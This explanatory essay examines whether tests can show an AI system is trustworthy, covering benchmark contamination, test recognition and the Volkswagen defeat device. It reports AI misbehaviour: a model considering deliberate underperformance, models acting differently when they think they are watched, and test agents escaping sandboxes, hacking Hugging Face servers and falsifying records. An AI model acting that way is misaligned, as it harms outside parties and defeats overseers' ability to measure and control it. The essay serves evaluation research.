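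Partial success like Qwen's is the most troublesome result for an examiner. It resembles the threshold with a possible exception, where even a hundred correct answers leave one number in doubt. Until someone finds out where the exceptions tend to occur, a few well-chosen questions can't replace a large random sample. The examiner then has to go back to estimating a failure rate, and for that she needs to know what situations the model will encounter.

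### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of behaviour could be enough to establish that something is intelligent. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. Suppose the conversation may last an hour. Two people can type only finitely many things in that time, so programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. A machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins like the current one, and type the next reply from it. It would pass the test just by looking up replies. Block thought that any intelligence the replies showed would belong to the programmers.

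For the adder, such a table would have one row for each possible history of inputs. If the inputs can change once a second, there are eight possible settings each second and 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, possible histories in ten seconds. A computer can store that many rows, each with the right values of X and Y. The table would pass any ten-second prediction test without representing any of the adder's gates or delays.

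The usual reply is that the table soon becomes physically impossible. A table for an 89-second adder test would need more rows than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If each word in a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 possible sequences of a hundred words, which take less than a minute to say. Any real machine that passes a long and unpredictable test must therefore use a more compact method than a table to produce its answers.

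Block had foreseen this reply. He needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. The reply therefore fails to defend the definition, but it is much more useful to a tester, who will never meet a physically impossible machine. Even then, it applies only to tests with too many possible questions to store. A learner can easily memorise the answers to a driving theory exam drawn from a list of a thousand questions. The shorter way also need not be understanding, since Hans's method was very short and involved none.

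Another reply is that trust requires only correct future behaviour. If a table gives the right answer in every situation its owner will meet, she loses nothing by relying on it, whether or not we would say it understands. This seems right, and it fits the aim in the 2017 paper, where understanding matters only as a reason for trust.

The reply doesn't help her find out whether she has such a table, though. Each row is separate, so a correct answer in one is no evidence about the next unless she knows something about how the programmers filled them in. If the answers come from a compact model of the circuit instead, a mistake about a delay will make many answers wrong, and a modest number of varied questions will probably reveal it. So two machines can answer every test question correctly and still deserve different amounts of trust in situations the tester didn't try. She doesn't need to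 know which kind of machine she has if she can draw her questions at random from the situations in which she will use it, but otherwise she has a good reason to look inside.

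## When behaviour in the test differs from behaviour in use

People who test for confidence, faults, weaknesses or understanding all assume that a system's behaviour in the test is a guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The customer with the letters can make her test letters typical by drawing them at random from her files, but she still has to assume that the program will treat a letter next year as it would treat the same letter in her test.

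Let f_use(x) be the probability that a system fails when situation x arises in use, and f_test(x) the probability that it fails when a tester presents the same situation. Even with a perfect operational profile, which gives the frequency of each x in use, the tester's results only estimate f_test. More tests make that estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to f_use. If a system fails in 1% of tests and 10% of uses, the tester will still estimate a failure rate of about 1% after a million tests.

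A system's behaviour in a test can differ from its behaviour in use because the test left out conditions that occur in use, or because the system had already learned the test. The system may also misread the task, not try, or recognise the test and change its behaviour.

### Agents in a command post

In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and suggest options to commanders. The department promised to test them rigorously. Richard and colleagues asked what conclusions tests of such a system can support. They identified eight assumptions behind established testing methods, and they think agents weaken all eight.

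| Assumption | What testers take for granted |
|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort the relevant behaviour into classes and try a few members of each |
| Known inputs | They can specify in advance what the system will take in |
| Fixed connections | The tools, databases and services that the system uses stay as they were in the test |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process |
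| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change to the system |
| Stable objective | The goal by which they judge the behaviour stays the same |
| Composability | A component behaves inside the whole system much as it did alone |
| Supervision | A human operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in |

One of their scenarios concerns bounded behaviour. An agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other exposes the main force by moving its screening unit an hour before the force commits itself. A tester who sorts proposals by type puts both under "reassign a unit" and may test only the harmless one. She could divide that category further, but the agent can combine units and data in more ways than she can list.

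The assumption about inputs fails when an agent chooses its own sources. Suppose an agent that tracks ships decides which sensors to consult, and a tester adds fog to see how well it copes. The agent may respond by consulting different sensors. If its tracking gets worse, the tester can't easily tell whether the fog or the change of sensors is responsible.

A network's connections can change quickly. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, so earlier test results describe a different network from the one now in use.

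Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents and of the methods, and did not measure them in experiments. They also worked from public documents, so secret military programmes may already deal with some of the problems. How much an assumption weakens surely also depends on the agent. An agent with no memory, three fixed tools and a single job is much closer to ordinary software than one that recruits other agents.

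A tester can close the gap between test and use by making the test more realistic or by keeping use close to the tested conditions. Richard and colleagues suggest constraints that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a block on moving a screening unit without a commander's approval. The tester then has to check the constraint and the agent's behaviour within it, which is a smaller job. Richard and colleagues also want testers to judge how the agent reached its plan as well as the plan itself, since an agent can reach a good plan by doing something forbidden. For the remaining differences, they rely on introducing the system in stages and monitoring it in service. That seems unavoidable for a system that changes as people use it, but the first evidence of a rare failure may then be an accident.

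A simpler difference between test and use affects chatbots. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may respond properly to an opening question but give harmful information later, after the user has gradually changed the context. Anthropic wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

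### A benchmark that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from twelve open-source projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a real bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before a human programmer resolved the issue. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems, and AI companies then widely used it to report their progress.

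In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was that models had been trained on some of the problems, since the projects and their repairs are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification code. This shows that each model had been trained on part of the test, though not how large a part.

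The other reason was the verdict rule. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a particular function name that the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. The remaining seven have other flaws.

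The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. But the audit was unlikely to find the opposite mistake, hidden tests that accept a wrong solution, because a model would appear to have solved those problems.

A model that has memorised the original repair can pass a flawed test that a solver working only from the description would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning the software release that had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

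This can even reverse a ranking. Suppose 418 of a test's 500 problems are sound and the other 82 are impossible to solve without having memorized the answer. Model A solves 80% of the sound problems and has memorized no answers, so it scores 66.9%. Model B solves only 75% of the sound problems but has memorized the answers to half of the flawed ones, so it scores 70.9%. A buyer who goes by the scores will choose Model B, even though it is worse at programming.

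The obvious remedy is to write new problems, but these can be faulty too. OpenAI first recommended an existing successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these problems were broken too. This time OpenAI also found tests so lenient that incomplete repairs could pass.

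OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models. Keeping these problems private would help keep them out of training data but would also stop outsiders from checking the verdict rule. A reasonable compromise is to let independent reviewers see the private problems and publish them once they are no longer in use.

### Guessing the wrong task

The bored child who ticked the boxes to make a pattern had the ability but got a low score. Language models can also do a different task from the one the tester has in mind. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a good example in November 2026.

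Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that compared six models' results on a safety test called "Respect Warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that models behave better in tests than in use.

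Hsu and Arnesen think the models often guessed wrongly what the test was about. The overall success rate was 46.1%. It was 61.3% when a model worked out that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions.

Attempts with the right guess therefore did 15 points better than average. That is more than the smallest gap between test and use but less than half of the largest, so wrong guesses may not fully explain the gaps. The models may also have guessed right mainly in the easier cases. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

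A system may also understand the task and deliberately underperform. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example, in which Claude 3.7 read in documentation that a high score on biology questions would prevent its release. The model considered giving wrong answers, then suspected that the test was really measuring its honesty and answered correctly. Its score was accurate, but a tester who saw only the answers wouldn't have known that the model had considered lowering it.

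The tester can state plainly what she wants, reword the task, and ask the system to describe the task. She can also briefly train a language model on similar problems with correct answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably already had the ability.

The system can do at least as much as it did in the best of these attempts, and it may be able to do more. This matters most to a tester who wants to claim that a model can't help anyone make a weapon. As with a failed search for weaknesses, a low score supports her claim only to the extent that her attempts would probably have revealed the ability if the model had it.

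### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators used to check a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their nitrogen oxide emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the work.

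Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both met the American limit in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat about 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

A car may emit more on the road than in a test for innocent reasons, such as hills and hard acceleration. The BMW's results made these a poor explanation for such large differences, since it had faced similar driving conditions. Volkswagen nevertheless told regulators for more than a year that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were to blame. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had admitted that software in its cars detected official tests and fully activated the emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

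The engineers exposed it by measuring the same cars without the conditions that marked a test, much as Pfungst had tested Clever Hans with a questioner who didn't know the answer. No number of further laboratory tests would have exposed it. Since 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass an emissions test on the road.

In Volkswagen's case, people wrote the software to deceive the regulator, but behaviour can also differ between test and use without anyone planning it. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researchers wanted to prevent fast copying, so they checked the organisms' copying rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes, which was all the researchers had selected for, and fast in all the others. A developer who keeps adjusting a language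 model until it passes her tests runs a similar risk.

### How often language models recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI encountered this problem in a joint September 2025 study. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered for a task. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested had caused part of the improvement.

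Developers now publish rates of test recognition in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares figures that Anthropic has given for its automated audits:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test recognition shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
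| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from an AI investigator that examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. A transcript counted only if the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence something it did. The share of transcripts in which a model merely recognised the test could be higher. The blogger complains that Anthropic hardly says whether recognition made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. This is fair, because the recognition rate alone is not enough to correct a test result.

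Infobae reports that in the study of warnings, the six models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test attempts. They also did so, wrongly, in 5% to 24% of the comparable cases from real use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the rate at which Chinese models recognised tests rose within a few months from almost zero to near that of American models.

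A few experiments have measured how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. These figures come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

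In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a broader experiment on ten models by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. How often they followed the rule differed, on average, by between about five and 50 percentage points depending on whether they had been told that someone might monitor their answers.

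These experiments suggest that some models do better in tests than in use, but the models in the study of warnings did worse in the test. A tester therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the one she measured. She has to find out how recognising a test affects the particular model and behaviour.

### A thousand clean tests

The damage that recognition does to a test is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a faulty system shows its fault in 1% of the tests that it doesn't recognise, and never in those that it does. If it recognises a share r of all tests, independently of everything else, its chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure is

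(1 − 0.01 · (1 − r))^1000

In Kovařík and colleagues' example of the case without recognition, a company wants to know whether its coding assistant will write insecure programs. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is faulty. The last column of the table uses the same starting odds with other values of r.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a faulty system passes all 1,000 | Probability that a system that passed is faulty |
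|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 99% | 0.90 | 48% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

If the assistant never recognises a test, the clean record is close to proof that it doesn't have this fault. If it recognises 90% of them, about 900 of the 1,000 tests are wasted, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. The company could make up for this by running 10,000 tests. If the assistant recognises every test, the company would learn nothing about this fault however many tests it ran, and a faulty assistant would write about 100 insecure programs in its first 10,000 tasks.

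The calculation is too optimistic if recognition depends on the type of test. Tests that strongly tempt a system to misbehave are often the most artificial, so the 100 tests the system doesn't recognise may be those least likely to expose the fault.

Kovařík and colleagues conclude that tests will probably become uninformative for more advanced systems unless testers account for those systems' ability to understand their situation and respond to it strategically.

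One response is to make tests more realistic, for example by using material from actual use, as Kissane and colleagues did for coding audits. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that this may not work for long, because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

Testers can also vary what the system believes about being tested, as in the experiment with the added line, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, recognising the test does little harm. But a system may not believe what the tester tells it, and one that behaves consistently on easy tasks may not do so when more is at stake. So it makes sense for testers to sample behaviour in actual use too, as the engineers did with the Volkswagens, although any failures they find this way have already affected somebody.

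### A test that broke into another company

Failures in a test can do harm outside it, although testers usually try a system before release because they expect such failures to be harmless. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' models because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another.

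The agents got past both barriers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to the company's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

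The break-in seems to have started with impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Many had already obtained the required data by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

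Investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face's investigators, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, believe they wanted the benchmark's data and solutions. METR's account is probably better, because METR had the agents' written reasoning while Hugging Face had to work from traces on its servers. But METR's account is also limited, because three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say those tools are often unreliable.

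The incident also spoiled the test as a measurement. Agents that share discoveries are not independent test cases, so their results don't show what each could do alone. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. A tester who relies on such a record may not be observing what the system did.

### Where a test environment ends

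OpenAI's sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet, although before July OpenAI could have described each sandbox as a separate test environment. A tester should draw the boundary around everything the system can reach, including things nobody expects it to use for the task. In a test of hacking ability, this boundary has to withstand the ability the tester is trying to measure. She doesn't yet know how great that ability is, so she should plan for the highest plausible result.

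She also needs to decide in advance what will make her stop. In late May, an OpenAI team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the board, and the staff on call advised against stopping it. After an outage and some repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after Hugging Face had made it public.

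To improve containment, OpenAI put every run in a stronger sandbox, at first blocked all outgoing network traffic, and removed the shared server. It also plans to test its barriers regularly and monitor models' reasoning more closely. OpenAI also cites task design as a factor, since the agents had no safe way out of an impossible task. A tester could give full credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done, which would remove at least one reason to cheat.

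Containing a test by cutting its outside connections makes it safer, but less like the work of an agent that has internet access in ordinary use. The July tests also differed from ordinary use because the models ran without ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI later found that with these in place, the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The tests may therefore have greatly overstated the danger to customers, but they did damage a company that had no part in them.

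OpenAI first viewed the attack as mainly a security problem, but its September paper, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes it to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. If that is right, stronger security would address only part of the problem, because the same models could do similar things on any hard task that gives them a reason to.

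California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and the larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an escape from a sandbox during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.
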